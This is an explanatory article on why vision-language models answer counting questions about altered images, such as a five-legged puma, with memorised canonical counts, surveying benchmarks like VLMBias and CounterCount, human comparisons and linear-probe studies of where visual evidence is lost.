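# Why vision-language models favour memorised counts over labelled examples and visual evidence

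## How a vision-language model arrives at a count

A vision-language model is a neural network that takes images and text as input and answers in text. Examples include GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, all released in 2025. People use these models to read scanned documents, describe photographs and answer questions about pictures, some of which require counting.

Vo, Dang and colleagues (2025), in *Vision Language Models Are Biased*, gave several models a realistic picture of a puma with five legs and asked, "How many legs does this animal have?" Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet answered four, and also gave the usual number for every other animal in the set that had an extra leg. GPT-4.1 did better, but got only about one in ten of these pictures right. When shown an ordinary puma, the models name it and correctly answer four.

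### From pixels to a number

Many open models consist of three networks in a row. One example is LLaVA-OneVision-S, a small model whose internals Vo and colleagues examined. Its vision encoder divides the picture into small patches and turns each patch into a list of 1,152 numbers. A projection then converts each of these into a list of 896 numbers, the length that the language model, Qwen2, uses for words. Qwen2 receives the picture and text as tokens in one long sequence, which in the running example holds the patches of the puma and its background, along with the words of the question.

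The language model produces a count the same way it produces any other text, with no separate counting step. It assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary as the next piece of text, the software picks one, and the process repeats with that token added to the sequence. Vo and colleagues asked for the answer as a number in curly brackets, so for a model that answers directly, the count depends on how much probability "4" and "5" each receive after the opening bracket. The network may have counted the legs one by one before assigning those probabilities, but the procedure doesn't require it.

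Reasoning models, such as OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini, are trained to write intermediate reasoning before they answer. They produce a count by the same mechanism, except that the reasoning is added to the sequence before the number, so the number depends partly on it. For example, the model may have written that the animal is a puma and that pumas walk on four legs, or it may have listed five separate legs.

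*PhD* (Liu, Fu and colleagues, 2024), a test set for answers that contradict the picture, describes three points along this path where things can go wrong. The encoder's output tends to capture the gist of a scene and lose fine detail, which hurts counting in particular. When the picture and the accompanying text disagree, the language model favours the text, because it learned mostly from text. And when it chooses the next word, it may rely on stored knowledge and disregard the image tokens. Strictly, only this last failure is a remembered fact overriding a picture, though a blurry encoding of the puma's legs would make the model more likely to rely on memory. This account is an argument from how the parts fit together, and finding out where the fifth leg is actually lost takes experiments on the inside of a model.

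Not every model has this three-part layout. Vo and colleagues distinguish between models that attach a vision encoder to a language model already trained on text and models that learn from text and images together. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic have not published the full designs of the models that miscounted the puma, so the layout is at best a guide to how those models work.

### What the answer can draw on

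A model's prior is what its training makes it likely to predict before it processes the image or prompt. *In-Context Learning Can Help Vision-Language Models Overcome Training Priors* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) defines it as a statistical regularity from the training data that biases later predictions. This definition covers facts a model could have learned from text alone, such as the number of legs on a puma, and visual patterns, such as the pose in which photographs usually show an object.

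The canonical answer is the count that is normally true of a subject, such as four legs for a puma. (Some papers call it the "prior answer" or "biased answer".) A counterfactual image is one altered so that the correct count differs from the canonical answer, and the original image is its unaltered counterpart. An experimenter learns very little from a correct "four" on an original image, because remembering and looking give the same result. With an image of a five-legged puma, remembering gives "four" and looking gives "five".

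Wang and colleagues describe two ways a model can arrive at a leg count: it can recognise the animal and recall its typical number of legs, or it can find the visible legs and count them. Both depend on the image. When the image shows a puma with five legs, its head, coat and build lead the model to recall "four", while the visible legs support "five", and all of this information comes through the same encoder.

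They write the answer as a mixture over such routes. With only two routes, the chance of a correct answer on the puma is

P(five) = P(count) × P(five | count) + P(recall) × P(five | recall).

Suppose an image shows five of something and the canonical answer is four. In this invented example, counting yields five nine times out of ten, recall never does, and recall has 90 per cent of the weight. The model then answers correctly 9 per cent of the time, although it counts well. A model that always counted, but very badly, could score the same. Researchers therefore also report the bias rate, the share of answers on counterfactual images that equal the canonical answer. If most wrong answers are four, that suggests recall, but a model that counts poorly could also easily mistake five for four. The routes are a modelling device, and nobody reads their weights directly off a network.

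Besides memory and the pixels of the image in question, a model can draw on the text and labelled images around it. A demonstration is a worked example in the prompt that pairs an image with its label or answer. Zero-shot prompting uses no demonstrations, and few-shot prompting uses a small number. In-context learning is any change in a model's answers that demonstrations cause without changing its weights, the numbers set in training. In the equation above, Wang and colleagues have the demonstrations affect how much weight each route gets, so a few examples of counted legs would make counting more likely and recall less likely.

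In the few-shot test by Vo and colleagues, the labelled examples showed different animals from the one the model was asked about. Each prompt showed one five-legged and one four-legged animal, with labels such as "This is a 5-legged animal", and then the animal in question. One prompt showed a warthog and an elk before asking about a cat. The label on the elk is true of the elk, but it is at most indirect evidence about the cat. It indicates that some animals in the set have extra legs and that the model should count the legs in the picture. If the cat has five legs, a model that answers "four" is wrong about the cat but has not contradicted the label. A summary that says the model "ignored the labels" can obscure this distinction, which still holds when the label adds that somebody has verified it, as in one version of the test.

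The hint in that experiment, by contrast, was a warning that the puma itself had an unusual number of legs. It didn't give the number, so a model could accept the hint entirely and still have to count the legs.

Text about the picture itself can influence a model's answer much more. Liu and colleagues tested this by placing a passage before yes/no questions about everyday photographs. They scored models on an index that is 1 for perfect answers and 0 for a model that always says yes. On counting questions, the open model Qwen-VL scored 0.611 with no passage, 0.332 when the passage contained a loosely misleading sentence, and 0.174 when the passage contradicted the photograph, even though the prompt instructed the model to follow the image if the two disagreed. On a separate set of images that defied common sense, its counting score with no passage was 0.475. False text therefore lowered this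 model's score more than strange pictures did, but the comparison is rough because only 62 of the strange pictures were about counting and the questions differed from those on the photographs.

### Questions that suggested their own answers

That sensitivity to text complicated the research. Between 2023 and early 2025, several groups built benchmarks, or standard sets of test questions, to measure how much models rely on memory when a picture contradicts it. Most of these benchmarks included a misleading statement, or at least the name of the subject, in the question. When a model answered wrongly, the error could have come from the wording, the memory, or both.

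*HallusionBench* (Guan, Liu and colleagues, 2023) contains 1,129 yes-or-no questions. A model can answer some of them without a picture, such as "Is New Mexico state larger than Texas state?" The researchers asked these questions with no image, with an original image and with one edited by hand, and for their strictest score a model had to be right on every version. GPT-4V, the best of the 15 models they tested, did this for 31.42 per cent of questions. The design is good enough to show that models fail to follow an edit. But the New Mexico question includes the names of both states and the comparison to make, so its wording would prompt the remembered fact even if the map were blank.

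Yes/no questions are also a weak test because some models mostly say yes. In *PhD*, Liu and colleagues showed models a photograph of a black motorcycle with a red bus behind it and asked whether the motorcycle was red. They paired every question like this with one whose correct answer was yes, but ten open models still said yes 69 per cent of the time on average. Ranking the models by how often they said yes almost exactly reversed their ranking by score. If someone asked these models whether the puma has four legs, a "yes" could come from the prior or from this habit of saying yes.

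Lee, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *VLind-Bench*, went furthest in separating the possible causes. One of their images shows the Statue of Liberty holding a sword. Before the test that mattered, a model had to pass three others:

- From common sense, it had to accept that the statue holds a torch and reject that it holds a sword.
- From the altered image, it had to confirm that the statue is there and that an umbrella is not.
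- Given the altered image together with a sentence stating that the statue holds a sword, it had to go along with the sentence.

The researchers removed the sentence only after these checks, then asked about the sword and the torch from the image alone. The test with the sentence is useful because it identifies models that refuse to affirm anything contrary to common sense, whether they read it or see it. Under this procedure, every model except GPT-4o relied heavily on its prior. However, the perception check shows only that a model recognises the statue, not that it can make out the sword. A similar check for the puma would confirm that the model recognises the animal without testing whether it can see the fifth leg. The statements in the final test also still name both the statue and the torch.

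Luo, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Probing Visual Language Priors in VLMs*, asked for a single-word answer instead of yes or no. Their benchmark, ViLP, has 300 questions with three images each, one that fits the expected answer and two that contradict it. They required that the question alone make the expected answer highly probable. They also added a "distractor fact" before the question, a true statement meant to make the expected answer even more likely. Without any image, GPT-4o gave the expected answer 92.33 per cent of the time with these facts and 71.33 per cent without them, so the text favoured the expected answer as intended.

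The distractor had a less consistent effect on models that could see the images. On the contradicting images, the misleading sentence helped GPT-4o, which scored 66.17 per cent with it and 56.00 per cent without it. LLaVA-1.5-13B, an older open model, fell from 41.50 per cent without the distractor to 35.33 per cent with it. Luo and colleagues suspect that the extra sentence made the question clearer to GPT-4o. Whatever the reason, a score from such a test combines the influence of the prior with that of the prompt, in proportions that differ by model. Vo and colleagues point out that removing the distractor doesn't fully solve this, because many of the remaining questions still name their subject. One, for example, asks which city Red Square is in. Only 12 of the 300 questions ask for a count.

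A neutral counting question removes most of these possible causes. "How many legs does this animal have?" contains neither "puma" nor "four", and because it asks for a number, a tendency to say yes cannot affect the answer. If "four" comes from memory, the image must have prompted it, because the question would fit an ostrich equally well. Perhaps one ambiguity remains, since a pedantic reader could take the question to be about the species rather than the individual animal. Vo and colleagues also used the wording "Count the legs of this animal", which leaves less room for that reading. Across all their counting and illusion tasks, the five main models were only 1.2 percentage points more accurate with the second wording.

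In a test of whether neutral wording matters, putting the names back into the questions lowered accuracy for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and o4-mini by 4.75 points, averaged over seven kinds of image. The largest drop was o4-mini's on chess and xiangqi (Chinese chess) boards with a piece missing or replaced, from 44.10 to 15.62 per cent. Naming the animals made no difference to accuracy, which was already zero for Claude and 0.18 per cent for o4-mini when the question said only "this animal".

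## The canonical answer and how altered images expose it

When the question names neither the subject nor the number, only the picture can prompt a model to answer with a remembered count, so the choice of pictures matters a great deal. The five-legged puma comes from VLMBias, a benchmark that Vo and colleagues presented at the machine-learning conference ICLR 2026. They took subjects with a well-known count, changed the count in the picture, usually by one, and asked five models to count.

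### Seven kinds of picture

To make the animal images, Vo and colleagues first had o4-mini list 100 well-known species. Gemini 2.0 Flash, a Google model that can generate and edit images, drew each animal from the side and then added a leg, in four attempts per animal. The researchers inspected the results by hand, discarded those with the wrong number of legs and kept one clear picture per animal. This left 91 animals: 23 birds with three legs and 68 mammals with five. The inspection was essential because image generators also tend to draw the canonical count. When the researchers asked Gemini 2.0 Flash for an Audi with five rings in its badge, it often drew the usual four.

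GPT-4o drew the altered logos, which then appeared on cars and athletes' shoes. The researchers chose these settings to make the task harder, because in an early trial o4-mini had correctly counted four stripes on an Adidas logo against plain white. VLMBias scores therefore show how models do on pictures chosen to bring out the failure, not how often they miscount in ordinary use.

The researchers made the remaining pictures with code, which gave them exact control over what changed. The table lists results for all seven subject areas, averaged over Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini.

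| Subject area | Alteration | Pictures | Accuracy (%) | Bias rate (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Animals | One extra leg | 91 | 2.12 | 94.14 |
| Car and shoe logos | Extra rings, points, prongs, stripes or curves | 69 | 6.13 | 92.99 |
| National flags | One star or stripe more or fewer | 40 | 9.25 | 88.92 |
| Chess and xiangqi pieces | One piece missing or replaced | 48 | 26.25 | 67.92 |
| Game boards | One row or column more or fewer | 28 | 2.26 | 93.45 |
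| Optical illusions | Geometry that makes the textbook answer wrong | 132 | 50.87 | 49.05 |
| Patterned grids | One cell that breaks the pattern | 56 | 22.44 | 43.45 |

The models saw each picture at three sizes and answered both neutral wordings of the question, "How many" (Q1) and "Count" (Q2).

With each subject area weighted equally, mean accuracy was 17.05 per cent and the mean bias rate was 75.70 per cent. Two of the areas, illusions and grids, complicate these averages. Half of the illusion pictures are unaltered originals, and the questions take a yes or no, so a model that always gives the textbook answer gets about half of them right. GPT-4.1 came close to this, scoring 92.17 per cent on the originals and 5.05 per cent on the altered versions. Claude 3.7 Sonnet was the exception, and did better on the altered illusions than on the originals. Vo and colleagues invented the grids,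 so the expected answer there is the number suggested by the surrounding cells, not a remembered fact. Without these two areas, mean accuracy falls to 9.2 per cent and the mean bias rate rises to 87.5 per cent, which better reflects the effect of remembered counts.

To check that the models recognised the subjects, the researchers first showed them 66 unaltered pictures and asked what each subject was and how many legs, stripes or pieces it had. For the illusions, they asked for the name, the question that usually goes with it and the right answer. All five models scored 100 per cent, so ignorance of the subjects can't explain the later errors, though an inability to count still could.

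### What the bias rate adds to accuracy

Two reasoning models in the study had similar accuracy but made different kinds of errors. Over the seven areas, o3 scored 18.50 per cent and xAI's Grok-4 scored 17.71 per cent. But o3 gave the canonical answer 74.81 per cent of the time and Grok-4 only 54.32 per cent, so Grok-4 made far more errors of some other kind. A prior can explain most of o3's mistakes and a smaller share of Grok-4's.

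A model that simply counted badly would spread its answers over several numbers. On the animals, the five main models hardly did so: 2.12 per cent of their answers were correct, 94.14 per cent were canonical, and less than 4 per cent were anything else. (An appendix to the paper describes the 94.14 per cent as a share of the wrong answers, but the figure is a share of all answers. Among the wrong answers alone, the share is about 96 per cent.)

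A model that counts but misses a leg, which is easy to do in a side view, could also produce the animal results. The flag and game board results rule out this kind of error as the explanation, because Vo and colleagues added elements to some images and removed them from others. A model that tended to miss one stripe would give the canonical count on a flag with an extra stripe but two below it on a flag with a missing stripe, so its bias rate would be near half. The actual rates were 88.92 per cent for flags and 93.45 per cent for boards, so the models must usually have returned the canonical count whether the true number was higher or lower.

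Results on plainer images support the same conclusion. The row-and-column task is adapted from an earlier test, BlindTest, in which Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 74.26 per cent on simple grids. Its successor, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored 1.79 per cent on the altered game boards. The grids were different, so the size of the drop means little, but a model that was generally unable to count rows would not have reached the earlier score. Vo and colleagues also wrote the subject's name, such as "Adidas", across the top of each picture. This lowered accuracy by 4.49 points on average, although the name did not hide the stripes.

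The errors were also stable. Vo and colleagues ran the whole benchmark five times with o4-mini and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and each model's accuracy varied by less than a percentage point. On a typical question, more than nine in ten of a model's answers were the same. Even when one right answer out of five was enough to count a question as solved, o4-mini solved only 30.16 per cent and Claude 22.93 per cent. Asking again and taking the most common answer would therefore have helped little. The models' stated confidence was not a useful warning either. When the researchers asked for it afterwards, it averaged 84.73 per cent for o4-mini and 97.77 per cent for Claude.

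The final question, Q3, was yes/no. For the mammals it was "Is this an animal with 4 legs?" All five models answered correctly on every original image, where the correct answer is yes. On the altered images, where the correct answer is no, their mean accuracy was 25.11 per cent, and the best model, o4-mini, reached 29.61 per cent. Vo and colleagues take this as confirmation that the models cannot tell an altered subject from an ordinary one.

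This is weaker evidence than the counts, since some models mostly say yes whatever the question. Some of the questions were also about identity rather than number. The researchers showed models a car badge with five rings and asked whether it was an Audi logo, and showed them a flag with a missing star and asked whether it was that country's flag. Someone who had noticed the change could still reasonably say yes to either question.

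### People under time pressure

Models might score low on altered images because the images are hard to interpret. To check, Vo and colleagues had 78 people count the animals' legs online. Each person answered ten questions, half on original images and half on altered ones. Each image stayed on screen for a fixed time, but people had no time limit for reading the question and choosing an answer from a list.

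| Viewing time | People | Accuracy on originals (%) | Accuracy on altered images (%) | Bias rate (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 seconds | 18 | 93.33 | 50.00 | 34.44 |
| 0.5 seconds | 16 | 98.75 | 70.00 | 17.50 |
| 1 second | 28 | 97.86 | 82.86 | 14.29 |
| 2 seconds | 16 | 100.00 | 93.75 | 5.00 |

People got 75 of 80 altered animals right with two seconds to look, so the extra legs are visible and most of the pictures are unambiguous.

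At the shortest viewing time, a fifth of a second, people still did well on ordinary animals but got only half of the altered ones right. Of their 45 wrong answers, 31 were the canonical count. Hurried people, like the models, seem to recognise the animal and fill in the number. The tendency towards the canonical answer is therefore not unique to neural networks, but people differ from the models in how quickly it fades when they have time to look. The comparison is loose, though. Half of the pictures in each session had an extra leg, so a participant who spotted one would have known to look for more, whereas the models in the main test had no such run of examples. The groups were also small, and most participants were young and had a university degree.

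### Whether the pictures are at fault

The choice of image generator could also bias the results. Gemini 2.0 Flash drew the animals, and Gemini 2.5 Pro, also from Google, was among the models tested. If a model performed better or worse on images from its own family, the ranking would be unfair.

Vo and colleagues compared the families and found no such pattern. On the animals, which a Google model drew, Gemini 2.5 Pro gave the canonical answer every time, but so did Claude 3.7 Sonnet, whose developer had no part in making the pictures. On the logos, which OpenAI's GPT-4o drew, the three OpenAI models had slightly lower bias rates, between 88.73 and 91.18 per cent, against 96.79 for Claude and 98.04 for Gemini. But the OpenAI models also had the lowest bias rates on the animals, so the identity of the generator is a poor explanation for the difference. It also can't explain the results on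 the flags and boards, which were generated with code.

Image size made little difference. Mean accuracy was 15.43 per cent when the longer side of the picture measured 384 pixels and 18.28 per cent at 1,152 pixels. The largest gain was 5.91 points, by o4-mini. This doesn't rule out that some details were too small in the original pictures, because enlarging a generated picture adds no new information.

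Car badges are the clearest case where size may matter. A badge takes up a small part of a photograph of a car, and the models counted its elements correctly only 0.44 per cent of the time, against 17.57 per cent for the logos on shoes. They also did slightly worse on birds' legs than on mammals' legs, which are thicker. If a model can't make out a badge, the canonical count is a sensible guess, but that guess raises the bias rate just as much as detecting five rings and answering four. The bias rate shows that the number came from memory. Finding out why it didn't come from the picture requires other tests, such as removing the background or examining what the vision encoder passes on.

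### A larger set with a smaller gap

*CounterCount*, a benchmark from a second group (Alzahrani, Bin Hemid and colleagues, 2026), applies the same basic idea to different pictures. The first version of the paper appeared in May 2026, but the results below come from a later revision and include models released that summer. The benchmark has 554 pairs of images, each with an original and an altered version that differs only in the number of one part. The pairs cover 379 subjects in 17 categories, including mammals, vehicles, food, landmarks and mythical creatures. Google's image generator, Nano Banana, drew each original and then edited it. People checked every pair and had the generator try again until the count was right and the part was fully visible.

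The changes are often larger than in VLMBias, and include a giraffe with five heads, a car with six wheels and a gecko with one leg. Each question names the subject, as in "How many legs does this parrot have?", and offers four answers in random order: the true count, the canonical count and two others. Accuracy and bias hardly changed when the researchers replaced "parrot" with "animal" throughout, so naming the subject, normally a flaw in such a test, made little difference here.

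Alzahrani and colleagues tested 16 models, 14 of them open-weight. Mean accuracy was 91.6 per cent on the original images and 49.5 per cent on the altered ones. The models gave the canonical answer to 39.1 per cent of the altered images and some other wrong answer to 11.4 per cent, so about three in four of these errors were canonical. People scored 98.9 per cent on the originals and 97.5 per cent on the altered images. The human figures are majority votes of 25 people per image, all of whom had first passed a trial that included altered pictures, so they reflect careful viewing rather than a typical glance.

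A drop from 91.6 to 49.5 per cent is serious, but about half the size of the drop in VLMBias. Several differences between the two designs could explain this.

The multiple-choice format made little difference, even though a blind guess is right one time in four. When the models instead completed a sentence with a number of their own, accuracy on the altered images was 46.8 per cent and the bias rate was 39.3 per cent.

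The larger edits probably help, though less than one might expect. In CounterCount, the bias rate was 22 to 36 per cent when the edit added parts, depending on how many, and 64 to 67 per cent when it removed them. Even the upper figure for additions is far below the 94.14 per cent for animals with an extra leg in VLMBias. The contrast is sharper because CounterCount also includes removals, which are especially hard for the models and which VLMBias left out of its animal pictures, yet its overall gap is still smaller.

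A better explanation is what the models had to count. Alzahrani and colleagues give one example for each of their 17 categories, and in nine of these the canonical count is one, as with a cottage's chimney or a unicorn's horn. A second or third horn is easier to notice than a fifth leg among four that look much like it. For altered counts of two or more, accuracy fell as the number rose, from 69 per cent at two to 20 per cent at seven or more.

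Bias also depends on how strong the expectation is. For buildings, accuracy on altered images was 82 per cent and the bias rate was 9 per cent, which makes sense because cottages with three chimneys exist and a model may well have seen photographs of them. For insects and other crawling creatures, accuracy was 20 per cent and the bias rate was 73 per cent. On questions about body parts whose number is fixed by the species, CounterCount's results look much more like those of VLMBias. Its average bias rate is lower partly because it includes many subjects whose counts are less fixed.

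Lastly, no model appears in both studies, and most of the models in CounterCount came out after the VLMBias experiments. The published figures therefore can't show how much of the smaller gap is due to better models and how much to easier pictures.

Alzahrani and colleagues argue that the earlier benchmark's small edits, high counts and geometric shapes make it difficult to separate the influence of a prior from the ordinary limits of perception. This is a fair criticism of the car badges and the Go boards, which have 19 lines each way, but it is less convincing for the animals. Five legs is a low count, people could see the legs within two seconds, and the models did worse on the animals than on boards with 31 chess pieces.

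### Scores of newer models

Vo and colleagues added two models from the summer of 2025, GPT-5 and Grok-4, to their study. GPT-5 scored 30.72 per cent across the seven areas, the best result of any general-purpose model they tested, while Grok-4 did no better than its predecessors. More than half of GPT-5's lead over o4-mini came from chess and xiangqi pieces, where it scored 84.72 per cent. It scored 4.76 per cent on the animals, half the score of the older GPT-4.1.

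Some companies have since made large gains. The results table for ByteDance Seed's *Seed2.0*, a family of models that the Chinese company released in February 2026, includes VLMBias under the name "VLMsAreBiased":

| Model | VLMBias score (%) |
|---|---|
| Seed2.0 Pro | 77.4 |
| Seed2.0 Lite | 74.8 |
| Seed1.8 | 62 |
| Seed2.0 Mini | 58.4 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 50.6 |
| GPT-5.2 | 28 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 21.4 |

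These figures are not directly comparable with the earlier ones, because ByteDance Seed does not explain which questions it asked or how it scored the answers, and it took the Gemini figure from a technical report. But the score for GPT-5.2 is close to the one Vo and colleagues measured for GPT-5, which suggests a similar method. If so, Seed2.0 Pro gets roughly four times as many answers right as the best of the five original models. The table has no separate score for animals, so the gain may be uneven, as it was for GPT-5. The cause of the gain is also unclear, because Vo and colleagues released their images publicly, and training on these or similar pictures could raise a score without making a model better at noticing unexpected details in general.

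The spread between models matters as much as the top score. Seed2.0 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 came out within months of each other, but one scored more than three times as high as the other. By early 2026, it was no longer accurate to say that leading models as a group failed this test, but they had not all got past it.

CounterCount covers models up to the middle of 2026, tested with reasoning switched off. Claude Sonnet 5, from June, was right on 96.9 per cent of the original images, more than any other model, but on only 47.5 per cent of the altered ones. Two much smaller open-weight models scored lower on the originals but higher on the altered images, where Google's Gemma-4-31B reached 64.6 per cent and Alibaba's Qwen3.8-27B reached 62.1 per cent.

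Studies disagree on whether larger models are less biased. Vo and colleagues found that bias can increase with size. The bias rate rose from 58.96 to 72.31 per cent between the 12-billion and 124-billion-parameter versions of Pixtral, an open model, and from 52.56 to 67.94 per cent between two sizes of Qwen2.5-VL. They suggest that larger models have memorised more facts to fall back on. In most of the newer model families that Alzahrani and colleagues tested, however, larger versions were less biased and more accurate on altered images. Gemma-3 was the exception. The disagreement may come from differences in the models or the pictures, but it is evidence against a simple rule that more knowledge means more bias.

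High scores on ordinary counting tests do not guarantee that a model will count accurately in altered images. In ByteDance Seed's table, Claude Opus 4.5 scored 90.3 per cent and GPT-5.2 scored 91.2 per cent on CountBench, which uses ordinary pictures. Both scored below 30 per cent on VLMBias. For the strongest models of late 2026, Roboflow's *Object Counting Benchmark*, which also uses ordinary objects, gives 92.8 per cent for Claude Fable 5.2, 92.3 per cent for Gemini 4 Neon and 88.3 per cent for GPT-6.2 Sol. These models can evidently count, but the record of Claude Opus 4.5 is reason enough not to assume that they would do so when shown a puma with five legs.

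## Failing to see, failing to count and failing to use what was seen

A model that counts ordinary objects well but gives a five-legged puma four legs could have gone wrong in at least three places. Its image encoding may lack the fifth leg. The encoding may include the leg, but the language model may be bad at counting the legs. Or the model may have everything it needs to answer "five" and still answer from memory.

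The wrong answer looks the same in all three cases. *Do VLMs Perceive or Recall?* (2026) reports that many models keep their answer to a classic visual illusion after an edit has reversed the correct one. The possible causes it lists range from low image resolution to a tendency to continue with whatever text is most likely. Separating the causes takes tests for which they predict different results:

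| Cause of the wrong count | A classifier reads the encoder's output | The model counts plain shapes with no usual number | The picture hides what identifies the animal |
|---|---|---|---|
| The encoding lacks the leg | It can't tell four legs from five | Good, if the shapes are clear | No more correct answers |
| The model counts poorly | It can tell them apart | Poor | No more correct answers |
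| The model answers from memory | It can tell them apart | Good | More correct answers |

A model can fail for more than one reason. If it counts poorly and also relies on memory, hiding the rest of the animal should change some of its answers of "four" to correct counts and others to different wrong counts.

### Reading the leg count from inside a model

Vo and colleagues ran the first of these tests on LLaVA-OneVision-S, the small open model described earlier, using linear probes. A linear probe is a simple classifier trained on a model's internal activations to test whether they carry a given piece of information. The model's own weights stay fixed. The probe takes a list of numbers x from some stage of the model, multiplies each by a learned weight, adds the results and converts the sum to a probability:

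P(five legs) = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·x + b)).

Here w is the list of weights and b is a constant. A probe this simple can do little counting itself, so if it succeeds, the activations must already separate four-legged from five-legged animals fairly directly.

The 91 animals in the benchmark were too few to train on, so the researchers generated 6,594 pictures of mammals by the same procedure. They used 5,598 for training, 300 for validation and 696 for testing. They took activations from the output of the vision encoder, the output of the projection and the last layer of the language model. At each of these stages they averaged the activations over the tokens, which left one list of 1,152 or 896 numbers per picture, and trained a probe to tell four legs from five. They also gave the whole model the counting task.

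The researchers repeated this on two other sets of pictures. One showed only the lower half of the animals, where the legs are. The other showed four or five plain rectangles, which have no canonical count.

| Accuracy (%) | Whole animal | Cropped to the legs | Rectangles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probe before projection | 95.26 | 95.98 | 99.42 |
| Probe after projection | 91.24 | 93.39 | 98.41 |
| Probe at the last layer | 89.08 | 95.40 | 100.00 |
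| The model's own answers | 49.71 | 41.95 | 65.52 |

The first column is strong evidence that the encoder captures the fifth leg, at least in this model. The encoder's output separates four-legged from five-legged animals about 95 per cent of the time, and most of that information survives to the last layer. Yet the model's own answers are right only half the time, because it almost always answers "four" rather than guessing at random. It called 99.43 per cent of the five-legged animals four-legged. Half of the test pictures showed four-legged animals, so always answering "four" would score 50 per cent.

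Vo and colleagues conclude that the encoder detects the extra leg and the language model overrides it with memorised knowledge. They take the decline from 95.26 to 89.08 per cent as a sign that the language model gradually shifts its representations towards the memorised answer. The rectangles show no similar decline, which is consistent with that reading. But the decline is only six points, while the gap between the last probe and the model's answers is 39, so most of the failure occurs between the information in the last layer and the output word.

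### Counting without a remembered answer

This model's errors on rectangles show that memory is not its only problem, since rectangles have no usual number to remember. The model scored 65.52 per cent on them, against at least 98 per cent for the probes. It therefore fails to report a count that its activations contain even when no remembered fact interferes.

Weak counting must account for some of the errors on animals too, but its share is unclear. Subtracting one score from the other would not give that share, because rectangles and legs differ in more than familiarity. Vo and colleagues also don't report which wrong numbers the model output for the rectangles. It might output "four" more readily than "five" whatever the objects are, which would be a different kind of bias.

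The results for cropped animals suggest the same weakness, since removing part of the cue made the model recall less but did not make it count the legs. When only the legs were visible, the share of "four" answers fell from 99.43 to 78.30 per cent, as one would expect if the model had been answering "four" because it recognised the animal. But accuracy also fell, to below the score from answering "four" every time.

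*Vision language models are blind* (2024), an earlier paper with some of the same authors, found a similar gap on tasks with no familiar subject, such as deciding whether two circles overlap. Models often got these wrong, yet linear probes on the features of one common encoder, CLIP, were at least 99.47 per cent accurate on both tasks they were tested on. For counting, the failure may occur at the last step, when the model maps an internal quantity to a number word. Zhang's *Seen but Unsaid* (2026) cites work by Pang and colleagues from the same year that locates the bottleneck there.

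"The model has the evidence but doesn't use it" therefore describes two different failures. A remembered number may override the evidence, or the model may be unable to turn the evidence into an answer even when no remembered number interferes. The probe results on animals look the same in both cases, and only the rectangles show that the second failure occurs.

### What a successful probe leaves open

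LLaVA-OneVision-S has a language model of about half a billion parameters and was not among the five models in the main VLMBias results. Outsiders can't probe GPT-4.1 or Claude 3.7 Sonnet, because their activations are not public. *Vision language models are blind* argues that if the encoders of very small models carry enough information, those of larger ones probably do too. That is reasonable for encoders, but a larger language model might lose the information in a different place, or not lose it at all.

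The comparison is also uneven. The probe chose between two answers, while the model could give any number. About half of the probe's training pictures showed five legs, whereas a model trained on ordinary photographs has had almost no examples of five-legged mammals. Suppose the encoding of a picture favours five legs over four by 19 to 1. A classifier that treats the two counts as equally likely beforehand would answer "five" and be right 95 per cent of the time. A system that treats four legs as a thousand times as likely beforehand would still favour "four", by about 53 to 1, even though it used the evidence correctly. On this view, the model takes the fifth leg into account, but the encoded evidence is too weak to outweigh its prior expectation.

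This can't be the full explanation, since people also expect four legs, yet they counted five correctly once they had two seconds to look. The evidence in the picture is very strong, but it may be weaker by the time it reaches the language model, and a probe's accuracy on a balanced set doesn't measure how strong it still is. A better comparison would check whether the model gives "5" a higher probability for five-legged animals than for four-legged ones, even when "4" is its most likely answer. Zhang made a similar correction before comparing models with probes on a different task, matching shapes across two images. The correction closed the small gap between model and probe for one two-billion-parameter model on familiar shapes, but left a gap of about 20 points for a related eight-billion-parameter model.

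The benchmark's five-legged animals are edited versions of ordinary ones. If only the five-legged training pictures were edited, the probe could have learned to detect traces of the editing instead of the extra leg. Cropping the pictures to the legs left the probe's accuracy unchanged, but that would be consistent with detecting either the leg or editing traces around it.

A probe may decode information that the model does not use. Vo and colleagues averaged over tokens, whereas a model produces its answer from the activations at one position, the end of the prompt. Information in the image tokens may never reach that position, and even if it does, the model's output may not depend on it.

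Zhang gave Qwen3-VL-8B, an open model from Alibaba, a marked shape in one image and four candidates in another, and asked it to choose the match. For irregular squiggles, the model chose correctly 41 per cent of the time, while a probe reading its activations at the answer position identified the match 64 per cent of the time. Zhang then deleted the component of the activations that the probe was reading, or made it two or four times as large. These edits changed the model's accuracy by at most 0.2 points. Adding a signal for a specific answer letter at the same layer did change some answers, so the layer could influence the output. The model was therefore not using the information the probe had found to choose its answers.

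Nobody appears to have done the same for leg counts in LLaVA-OneVision-S, so the 89.08 per cent at its last layer shows that the information is available somewhere in the network, but not that the model arrived at "five" and then suppressed it.

A failed probe would have been even harder to interpret. *Where Do Vision Language Models Fail at 3D Reasoning?* (2026) compares its probes with copies trained on shuffled answers, and notes that a score close to the copies' score shows only that this kind of probe recovered little. The information may still be present in a form that averaging destroys.

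### The same gap in other models

The gap between encoder and answer extends beyond one small model. Fu, Bonnen and colleagues (2025), in *Hidden in plain sight*, compared open vision-language models with a direct readout of their own vision encoders on six visual tasks, including judging depth and finding matching points in two images. The encoders did well, but the full models did much worse, often performing near chance.

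Fu and colleagues then tested three possible causes. They probed every layer of the language model to see whether visual information decays there, and found accuracy close to that of the vision encoder throughout. They also trained one, five or ten extra vectors to place in front of the prompt, to see whether the wording of the question was the cause. This helped a little, but the gains levelled off. Finally, they fine-tuned the encoder, the projection and the language model separately. Training the language model gave the largest improvement, reduced its preference for particular answer options and changed where it attended in the image. They conclude that the bottleneck is the language model's use of visual information.

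None of the six tasks involved a canonical count, so the result supports underuse in general but is weak evidence about memory. The finding that information survives at every layer also has an exception. *Visual Representations inside the Language Model* (2025) probed the image tokens for the outlines of objects, a task called segmentation, and found that this information increases over the first two-thirds of the language model and then drops steeply. Separating one leg from its neighbours seems closer to segmentation than to judging depth, so the late layers could still lose information needed for counting, but the VLMBias probes make a large loss unlikely in the one model they cover.

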